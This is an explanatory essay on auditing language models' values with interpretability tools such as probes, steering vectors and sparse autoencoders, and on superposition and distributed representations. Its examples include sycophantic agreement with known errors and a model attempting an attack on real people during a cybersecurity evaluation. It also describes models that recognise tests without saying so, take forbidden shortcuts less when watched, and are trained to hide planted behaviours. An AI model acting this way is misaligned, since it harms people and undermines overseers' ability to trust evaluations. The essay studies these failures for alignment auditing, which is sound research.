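# Auditing a model's values when value-relevant concepts are not stored as discrete units

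## What an audit of a model's values tries to establish

An audit of a language model's values investigates whether the model is honest, how it treats harm and what it prefers. It is a form of alignment auditing, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Developers do much of this work themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Governments also take part. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), names four places where an overseer can look: a model's written reasoning, its outward actions, its messages to other AI systems and its internal activations.

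A model's internal activations are numbers, and an auditor has to work out what they represent. Many methods look for one neuron, direction or learned feature per concept. A model may not store a concept like honesty that way, and what an auditor can still conclude then depends on what the audit was meant to show. The example throughout is an assistant that agrees with its users, a habit researchers call sycophancy when it comes at the expense of the truth.

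### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long. The list then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network (whose individual numbers are the model's neurons) processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list. This running total, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

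An activation is the vector of thousands of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. To read an activation $\mathbf{a}$ along a direction $\mathbf{d}$, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the products. In two dimensions, with $\mathbf{a} = (3, 1)$ and $\mathbf{d} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the reading is $1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$. To change the activation, one adds a multiple of the direction. For example, $\mathbf{a} + 2\mathbf{d} = (4.2, 2.6)$, which raises the reading to 4.6. Reading a single neuron is the special case in which $\mathbf{d}$ has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align. If it is 0, the directions are orthogonal, and adding a multiple of one leaves the reading along the other unchanged.

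Researchers often find a direction by subtraction. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, built 200 pairs of prompts for each task. In the sycophancy pairs, a user offers a wrong answer to a trivia question in one prompt and a correct answer in the other, within the same template. Pandey recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

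$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{a}_i^{+} - \mathbf{a}_i^{-}\right)$$

Rescaled to length one, the result is a direction along which activations for wrong users and for right users tend to separate.

### What an auditor can see

How much of a model an auditor can inspect depends on their access to it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe levels of access using terms from software testing. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds partial internal information, such as the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access gives the auditor the whole system, including the weights (the numbers learned in training), the activations and the gradients, and lets them train the model further. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation,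 training data and the developer's own test results.

A behavioural audit needs only black-box access, since it uses only the model's answers and actions. White-box methods read or change activations or weights. Four kinds of method recur in audits of values. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict whether a concept is present. An auditor adds a steering vector to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. Dictionary learning, whose main tool is the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. In a behavioural test, the auditor puts the model in situations where its answers and actions bear on the concept.

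### Representing, valuing and behaving

Suppose a user tells the model that the capital of Australia is Sydney. An auditor could make three different claims about the model. It *represents* the falsehood if its activations differ between true and false statements reliably enough to tell them apart. It *values* honesty if it favours the honest option when choosing, including when honesty conflicts with something else, such as the user's approval. It *behaves* honestly if it answers "Canberra".

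A model can represent that a claim is false and still agree with it. Pandey contrasts two accounts of why an assistant might agree with a user's mistake about Sydney: in "blind agreement", the model does not distinguish the error, and in "registered-but-overridden", it does but agrees anyway. Across twelve models with downloadable weights, between 40% and 87% of the attention heads that respond most to a mistaken user also respond most to a false statement on its own. Switching off the shared heads in Google's small Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly moved (69% to 70%), so the model could still tell true from false when it agreed.

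Two Meta models illustrate the gap between what a model represents and how it behaves. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time. Its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights with newer training on top, did so 3.5% of the time. Yet the two sets of heads overlapped by similar amounts, 57 of 72 in the older model and 51 of 72 in the newer one. An auditor who looked only for the overlap would have rated the models about the same, though the older one agreed with false claims eleven times as often. Pandey tested only single exchanges, and uses "lying" to mean a signal that separates true from false assertions, without making any claim about intent.

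A model can also behave honestly without representing the user's error or without having a general preference for honesty. An assistant trained to contradict users about geography would reject the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, which looks honest, but it would also reject the claim that Canberra is. Another assistant might represent the error and give the right answer, but only because it takes the conversation for a test in which corrections score well, and not because it has a general preference for honesty.

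A model can have a value without showing the matching behaviour if it is sincerely mistaken. An assistant that favours the honest option in every choice, but learned from bad data that Sydney is the capital of Australia, will agree with a user who says so, and it will not represent the claim as false. It is harder to say whether a model could value honesty with no representation of honesty at all. A set of narrow habits, such as correcting dates and admitting errors, might lead it to make the honest choice every time without any internal state that stands for honesty. Philosophers disagree about whether that would count as having the value.

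The same separation has turned up outside trivia. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its answers are evidence that it could represent the harm, but its values are less clear because it also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That reasoning could be an excuse from a model indifferent to harm or a mistake by a model averse to it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count the behaviour as important evidence of an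 alignment failure in either case.

### Why auditors want internal evidence

Behavioural evidence has several advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum any audit needs, noting that it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, requires no theory of the system's inner workings, and allows queries to be repeated easily. The paper also claims that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, which now looks too strong.

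One difficulty, as Casper and colleagues point out, is that auditors can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The result therefore depends on which inputs the auditor thought of, and a developer who knows the test can change the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying cause.

The newer difficulty is that models recognise tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to UK AISI figures in *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test environment identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour,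 and the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deception, argues that such awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations generally and becomes harder to detect as models improve.

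Models do not always behave better in tests, though. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. An auditor therefore needs to find out what the model thinks the test is about, which the transcript may not show.

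White-box methods can help investigate whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts. In 43% of them, the readouts connected an internal recognition of testing to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure does not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had tried something closer to that measurement on an earlier model by suppressing one internal vector for test awareness. According to a system-card passage on the forum page *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, this led to moderate increases in misaligned behaviour, while random vectors had much smaller effects.

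Activations can also carry information about sycophancy that the text does not. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) describes predictors that estimate how strongly a model leans towards the user's wrong answer, using the activation at the end of each sentence of its reasoning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, detection from activations beat detection from the text by 15.2 percentage points. In two Qwen models, the advantage was 3 to 5 points and appeared mainly for strong leanings, so an auditor gains much more from activations in some models than in others.

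### How to tell whether a method works

If a probe indicates that an ordinary model is dishonest and behavioural tests do not, researchers have no independent record to show which is right. They therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden trait, so that they can check an audit's findings against the truth. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 of them from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as sycophantic deference. They planted the behaviour using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it, and then trained the models not to confess to it. An AI investigator examines each model and then makes ten guesses, which another model compares with the planted behaviour.

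The weakness of the approach is that a planted trait may be represented differently in the model from one that arose in ordinary training. A related problem is that some training methods make a trait systematically easier to find, so Sheshadri and colleagues varied theirs.

For detectors that give a score, such as probes, the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

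$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Pandey trained probes on sycophancy and applied them to plain false statements. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on three models and 0.61 on a fourth. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. At 0.83, the probe scores a false statement higher than a true one in 83 of 100 random pairs.

AUROC doesn't show how many alarms will be false, because it doesn't account for how rare positive cases are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of sycophantic replies and 5% of the others. Its AUROC is high, at 0.925, but if 10 replies in 1,000 are sycophantic, it raises about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

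### The one-unit audit

In the simplest internal audit, the auditor looks for a discrete unit, which is a single neuron, direction or learned feature that carries only one concept. For example, the auditor finds the unit for sycophancy, tracks it over many conversations, and reports how often it is active. This approach is appealing because one number per concept is easy to monitor and to explain to a regulator. The procedure needs four premises to support a conclusion about the model's values.

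1. The concept has a unit.
2. The auditor can find it.
3. The unit means the same in every context.
4. The model uses it.

Early work on neural networks studied neurons one at a time, in line with neuroscience's "neuron doctrine", and found many that respond to several unrelated things (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers then turned to directions in a model's activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions, combines concepts by adding their vectors, and expresses a concept's intensity by the vector's length. Sharkey and colleagues judge that this is true of some concepts, but that the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, is false for some models. Even where the hypothesis holds, directions may overlap, because a model can store more concepts than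 it has dimensions (superposition).

An auditor could miss a unit that exists, or mistake something else for it. Sharkey and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders trained on general text that generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, though ones trained on chat data did. A wrong label is harder to notice. Pandey's "sycophancy direction" comes from contrasting users who are wrong with users who are right, so it may be closer to "this user is mistaken" than to "I am about to agree". If so, an auditor who treated a high reading as sycophancy would flag an assistant that noticed the user's error and corrected it.

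Sycophancy is already a hard case for the third premise. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates agreement with a user's factual errors from agreement with a user's opinions, and reports AUROC above 0.90 for probes tested on the kind they were trained on. When the probes were tested on the other kind, AUROC fell by only 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on both kinds did as well as the specialised ones, so one classifier could cover both if the auditor thought to include both in training. Pandey similarly found that the direction for opinion agreement was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness (absolute cosine below 0.14), although many of the same attention heads wrote both. A monitor trained only on factual errors could therefore easily miss an assistant that agrees with its users' political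 opinions to please them.

The fourth premise links what a model represents to what it chooses. A probe that predicts sycophancy well shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, therefore use probes to locate the signal and then steer the model along the directions they found to see whether its behaviour changes. A change supports the premise, but a lack of change is harder to interpret, at least in large models. In Pandey's 70-billion-parameter models, restoring the shared heads' normal activity brought back the normal output, but knocking the heads out no longer had a clear effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other components can do the same work. An auditor who switched off those heads and saw no change would have been wrong to conclude that the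 model didn't use them.

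## What it means for a concept not to be a discrete unit

A concept can fail to be a discrete unit in at least seven ways, which can undermine different assumptions of the one-unit audit. Some matter little once the auditor looks beyond single neurons, but others mean that no single reading measures the concept, however good the tools are.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Some neurons in vision models, for example, respond to both poetry and dice. In a language model, an auditor might find a neuron that is active whenever the assistant gives in to a user, use it to detect sycophancy, and later discover that it is also active on recipes. That neuron is not a discrete unit for sycophancy, although something else in the model may be.

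In the mildest case, the concept has a clean direction that doesn't line up with any neuron. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores honesty along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and politeness along $(-0.8, 0.6)$. A reply that is honest and polite, each at strength 1, produces the activation $(-0.2, 1.4)$. Neither number means much alone, because both neurons take part in both concepts. But the two directions are orthogonal, so the readings are exact:

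$$(-0.2)(0.6) + (1.4)(0.8) = 1, \qquad (-0.2)(-0.8) + (1.4)(0.6) = 1$$

In this case the concept does have a unit, and only an auditor who inspects neurons one by one will miss it. The "truth direction" that Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 may be an example in real models. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a linear probe along this direction separates true from false statements across varied topics.

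There is no reason to expect concepts to line up with the individual entries of a residual stream vector, because those entries have no special status. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could transform such vectors with an invertible matrix $M$, build $M^{-1}$ into the weights that read them, and have a model that computes exactly the same outputs. Concepts do have some tendency to line up with neurons, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

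Superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions, is one hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity that researchers observe in neurons. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as in the two-neuron layer above, which has polysemantic neurons but only two concepts in two dimensions. Many researchers nonetheless treat polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition, which Lawrence Chan (2024) objects to in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

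Another of Chan's examples involves multiplication. Suppose a model estimates expected harm by multiplying severity $x$ by likelihood $y$. A small network can do this through the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

with neurons that respond to the sum and the difference. An auditor who varied severity and likelihood one at a time would see the same neurons respond to both and might conclude that the layer was overcrowded. In fact it would hold two quantities and have ample room for them.

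Chan also describes codes with no meaningful directions. A model could memorise a list of forbidden requests as arbitrary on-off patterns, like entries in a lookup table. No neuron or direction would then stand for "forbidden", so the concept would have no unit. Chan doubts that training produces the known constructions, some of which need extremely large or small weights, and thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models.

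### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that an activation consists of parts that one can understand independently. Linearity means that each part has its own direction. If concept $i$ is active at strength $x_i$ along direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the activation is

$$\mathbf{a} = \sum_i x_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

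The strengths can depend on the text in complicated ways, but the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect models to work this way because most of a model's computation is multiplication and addition. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step, whereas picking out a nonlinearly stored one would take several.

Testing the hypothesis requires a stricter definition. Park and colleagues gave one in 2024, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates. It uses pairs of output words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Write $\gamma(y)$ for the vector with which the model scores word $y$ as the next token. The concept has a linear representation if the difference within every pair points the same way:

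$$\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0) = \alpha\,\bar{\gamma}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The difference between the words in each pair must have the same direction $\bar{\gamma}$, though its length $\alpha$ may vary. Honesty has no such clear word pairs. One could compare activations for "I don't know" and a confident bluff, or for "Canberra" and "Sydney" as answers to a question about Australia's capital, but the two differences need not be parallel.

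Park and colleagues also show that concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal under a specially chosen "causal inner product" rather than the ordinary dot product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to change coordinates so that the two products agree, without changing the model's predictions. The ordinary cosine between an honesty direction and a politeness direction can therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

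Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which concepts one looks for. Researchers trained a transformer on moves in the board game Othello and found that linear probes could not recover whether each square was black or white, although more complex probes could. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda explains that the model plays both sides, so it represents each square as "my colour" or "opponent's colour". Linear probes for those concepts worked. Similarly, an auditor who probes for "left-wing answer" could get a poor result from a sycophantic model because its discrete unit represents "answer this user would like" instead.

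### The geometry of superposition

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, so under superposition some directions must overlap. The current account comes from Elhage and colleagues, who trace the idea back to earlier work on word embeddings. Taking the dot product of the activation with the direction for concept $j$ gives

$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

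The auditor wants $x_j$. The sum is interference from the other active concepts, each of which contributes in proportion to its strength and its overlap with $\mathbf{d}_j$.

Three concepts can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, for example with honesty along $(1, 0)$, politeness along $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and formality along $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The dot product of any two is $-0.5$.

| Concepts active at strength 1 | Activation | Honesty reading | Politeness reading | Formality reading |
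|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Honesty and politeness | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only honesty is active, its reading is correct, and setting negative values to zero removes the spurious readings. When politeness is active too, the honesty reading halves, although the reply is just as honest. An auditor who had set an alarm threshold of 0.7 using curt replies would miss the honesty in this one. When all three concepts are active, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if none were, so no method could recover honesty from it.

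Even the activation $(1, 0)$ is ambiguous, since honesty at strength 2 with politeness and formality at strength 1 would also produce it. Reading it as honesty alone requires assuming that few concepts are active at once, which researchers call sparsity. If each of the three concepts is independently active 1% of the time, the other two are both absent in 98% of the cases where honesty is active, so the reading is exact in those cases. If each is active half the time, the reading is exact in only 25% of the cases where honesty is active and falls to zero in another 25%.

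For an audit, the relevant sparsity is that of the conversations under investigation. Honesty, politeness and formality may rarely occur together in general web text, but all three are likely in a letter from a bank. Training can reduce the resulting interference. Elhage and colleagues found that small models tend to use perpendicular directions for concepts that often occur together, which removes the interference between them. But a model trained mostly on other kinds of text might not have learned to separate the concepts in a bank letter this way.

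Their experiments also show superposition appearing as sparsity increases. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$ into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Each number stands for one concept's strength, each column of $W$ is that concept's direction, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With five concepts of differing importance and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the inputs were zero. When the inputs were never zero, the network gave the two most important concepts a dimension each and dropped the other three. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four concepts in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, such networks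 never store more concepts than they have dimensions, because they cannot filter out the interference between concepts.

For three equally important and equally sparse concepts in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, as in the example above. Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each concept gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

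Here $W_i$ is the column for concept $i$ and $\hat{W}_i$ is that column rescaled to length one. For honesty in the triangle, the value is $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, so the three concepts share the two dimensions equally. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks too, but are much less sure about these shapes. Chan adds that any positive interference, however small, increases the toy networks' loss, whereas real networks presumably learn to filter out small amounts.

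### Why there is room for so many directions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, unlike in two dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly orthogonal, because their dot product is a sum of thousands of small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. For unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, the dot product's typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B.

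A counting argument that Chan mentions shows how many such directions fit. Pick a direction and rule out all those whose cosine with it is above $\varepsilon$ or below $-\varepsilon$. They make up at most a fraction $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$ of all directions. Pick another from the remainder, rule out its neighbours, and continue. The process cannot run out before the number of chosen directions reaches

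$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 390 million directions, compared with 4,096 exactly orthogonal ones. The number grows exponentially with the dimension $d$.

However, a model cannot use all of these directions at once. If $k$ other concepts are active at strength 1 along random directions in $d$ dimensions, the typical interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.1 for 41 other concepts and 0.5 for 1,024, which equals the interference from one overlapping neighbour in the triangle.

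Elhage and colleagues connect this limit to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering mostly-zero vectors from few measurements. Recovering a list of $n$ concept strengths, of which at most $k$ are nonzero, takes on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. If each concept is active in a fixed share of inputs, $k$ grows with $n$, and the number of recoverable concepts rises only in proportion to the number of dimensions. When concepts are rarer, more of them can be recovered from the same number of dimensions. A rare concept that is serious enough to matter to an audit, such as help with a bioweapon, may therefore be more likely to be in superposition than one active in most replies, such as politeness.

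Under superposition, each concept still has a direction, but a reading along that direction also picks up other concepts, so the concept isn't strictly a discrete unit. The direction is also harder to find. When there are no more concepts than dimensions and their directions are orthogonal, some rotation lines up every concept with an axis. Chan points out that no rotation can do this under superposition, which is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, whose lists of directions can have more entries than there are dimensions.

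### Distributed is not the same as superposed

The idea of spreading a concept over many neurons is much older than language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

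This definition does not depend on whether there are more concepts than dimensions. The honesty and politeness directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ form a distributed representation by Hinton and colleagues' standard, and both neurons are polysemantic, but nothing is in superposition. Concepts can also be in superposition when each is stored on a single neuron. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with one dimension sometimes stores two concepts in it, one as positive values and the other as negative. If these were honesty and politeness, the network could not represent a reply that is equally honest and polite, because the values would cancel.

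"Superposition" can have a broader meaning in the older literature, which may confuse readers. Van Gelder, in the dissertation *Distributed Representation* (1989), calls superposition the essence of distribution, but uses the word for any scheme in which one space represents several contents at once. The two orthogonal directions would count as superposed in that sense.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note that shares its title with the 1986 chapter, distinguishes two strategies that people call distributed. The example is sixteen coloured shapes, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code uses eight, four for colours and four for shapes, and represents a red square by activating "red" and "square" together. A dense code, which Olah treats as maximal superposition,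 uses only four neurons and gives each coloured shape one of the $2^4 = 16$ on-off patterns.

The two strategies draw on the same limited set of patterns, so patterns used for one are unavailable to the other. Four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, which can represent four concepts that combine freely or sixteen that never occur together, but not sixteen that combine freely. Value-relevant concepts have to combine, since a reply can be honest, polite and harmful at once. A dense code would represent them badly because it would need a separate pattern for each combination, and in general no linear probe could detect honesty across all those patterns.

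Overlap between patterns can also be useful. Hinton and colleagues note that orthogonal patterns prevent interference but also prevent automatic generalisation. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also become more likely to predict that gorillas do. In the same way, if a model's patterns for lying and for misleading overlap, training it not to lie will also change how it treats misleading statements. An auditor who finds a cosine of 0.3 between two value-relevant directions can't tell from that number whether the concepts are related or whether the directions overlap because the model has too few dimensions to make every concept's direction orthogonal.

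### Concepts that no single direction captures

Olah's local code also illustrates a concept spread over several units. It has four neurons for red shapes, such as red squares and red circles, but none for red itself. A linear probe can still predict "red" perfectly by adding up the activations of those four neurons. Olah argues that one shouldn't describe this network as having a "red" feature, although the probe's accuracy suggests that it does.

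A sparse autoencoder might learn separate features for requests about weapons, fraud, stalking and poison, but none for harmful requests in general. A probe trained on all four would work well, but later layers might use the four features separately and never combine them. Harm would then have no unit of its own, and the model would not use the direction the probe found. Further training could remove the model's caution about fraud without affecting the other three, and the probe's average reading would barely change. Sycophancy may be a real example, because Pandey found nearly orthogonal directions for factual correctness and opinion agreement.

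Other concepts may need a region with several dimensions. Whether a request is malicious depends on how much harm it would do and how deliberate that harm is. If the model stores these as two directions, malicious requests lie where both are high, and no single direction marks out that region. A reading along the diagonal adds the two, so a request with harm at strength 2 and no intent scores the same as one with both at strength 1. Reading intent alone would separate those two requests, but it would give a deliberate prank the same score as an equally deliberate poisoning.

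A concept that comes in degrees can lie along a curve. Suppose a model represents mild harm at $(1, 0)$, severe harm at $(0, 1)$ and catastrophic harm at $(-1, 0)$, all on a half-circle. An auditor who contrasts mild with severe cases obtains the direction $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Projecting each point onto this direction gives $-0.71$ for mild harm and $0.71$ for both severe and catastrophic harm, so the auditor cannot use it to distinguish the two worst levels.

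Curves like this exist in at least one real model. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati and colleagues had a small Llama-3.2 model read long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and predict the next one. The model's estimates of the mean and the spread lay along curved surfaces in activation space. Moving an activation in a straight line from one mean to another also changed the estimated spread. A reproduction, *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, found the same and showed that following the curve changed the mean while leaving the spread nearly constant. It also found that a probe trained to separate two neighbouring values worked only near those values, so it describes such a feature as a field of directions. These experiments concern arithmetic rather than values, though the reproduction suggests, without testing it, that a model's belief about whether it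 is being evaluated might have a similar shape.

An auditor may also need to look at more than a single activation. Adding up vectors for Alice, Bob and lying gives the same total for "Alice lied to Bob" and "Bob lied to Alice", so the model needs some way to record who lied to whom. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed multiplying each entry of a person's vector by each entry of the vector for their role, then adding the results for both people. The total for Alice as liar and Bob as victim then differs from the total for the reverse.

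Models may instead spread the information over several tokens. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses "ID vectors", which work by reference. In the example, the activations at "Alice" and "lied" might carry the same arbitrary label, and the match between them would encode that Alice is the liar. An auditor who read either activation alone would find a label with no meaning of its own. Information can also be spread over layers, if early layers represent that a user is wrong and later ones determine whether the model objects. An audit that looks for a unit at one layer and one token will find at most part of such a concept.

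Context can also change what a direction means. In *Proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) discusses a suggestion for finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting "cup without coffee" from "cup with coffee". In Smolensky's imagined network, the difference includes properties like hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain, which make up coffee in the context of a cup. Starting from a can of coffee or a coffee tree would give a very different pattern. Smolensky argues that the family resemblance among these patterns is enough for the network to treat them similarly.

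Researchers use the same subtraction to find value-relevant directions. Subtracting the representation of a dishonest doctor from that of an honest one might leave something about delivering bad news, while doing this for used-car dealers might leave something about disclosing faults. Averaging over many prompts, as Pandey did, keeps what the prompts have in common. But if all of them are trivia questions, the average also keeps whatever is specific to trivia, and the auditor may mistake it for part of honesty.

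This differs from interference, which also makes readings vary with context. In the triangle example, the honesty direction still represents honesty when politeness is active, and an auditor who knows how polite the reply is can correct the reading. That correction fails if the pattern for honesty itself changes between the surgery and the car lot. Directions for preference can also shift when a model adopts a different persona. An auditor who relies on such a direction has to recheck it in every context the verdict is meant to cover.

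## Whether value concepts in current models are discrete

Concepts can fail to be discrete units in all these ways, but that doesn't show how often they do in the models auditors examine. In late 2026 several researchers went back to studying single neurons, which most of the field had abandoned, and found them much easier to interpret than expected. Most of their evidence is about neurons in general, and only a few results are about harm or refusal.

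### The case for legible neurons

The most widely discussed argument is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. If superposition explained that evidence, a network short of neurons would put unrelated concepts in the same neuron merely because they rarely interfere, and knowing one of a neuron's concepts would barely help in guessing the others.

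The classic evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Another famous neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

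InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture and to weak tools. After later architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, but the smaller ones had coarser neurons. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If values follow the same pattern, a small language model might have one neuron for dishonesty, and a large one might have separate neurons for bluffing, flattery and fraud. An auditor who looked in the large model for a counterpart to the small model's neuron would then find only part of the concept.

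Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related functions as it grows during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

The essay's figures for language models count *poles*, which are the two signs a neuron's activation can take. In many current models, a neuron in one of the small networks that process each token (MLP layers) computes

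$$h = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

and adds $h\mathbf{w}$ to the residual stream. Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's input, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are learned vectors, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the neuron's fixed output vector. The first factor works as a gate, because SiLU is close to zero when its input is strongly negative. The second factor can have either sign, so the same neuron can add $\mathbf{w}$ in one context and subtract it in another.

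In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

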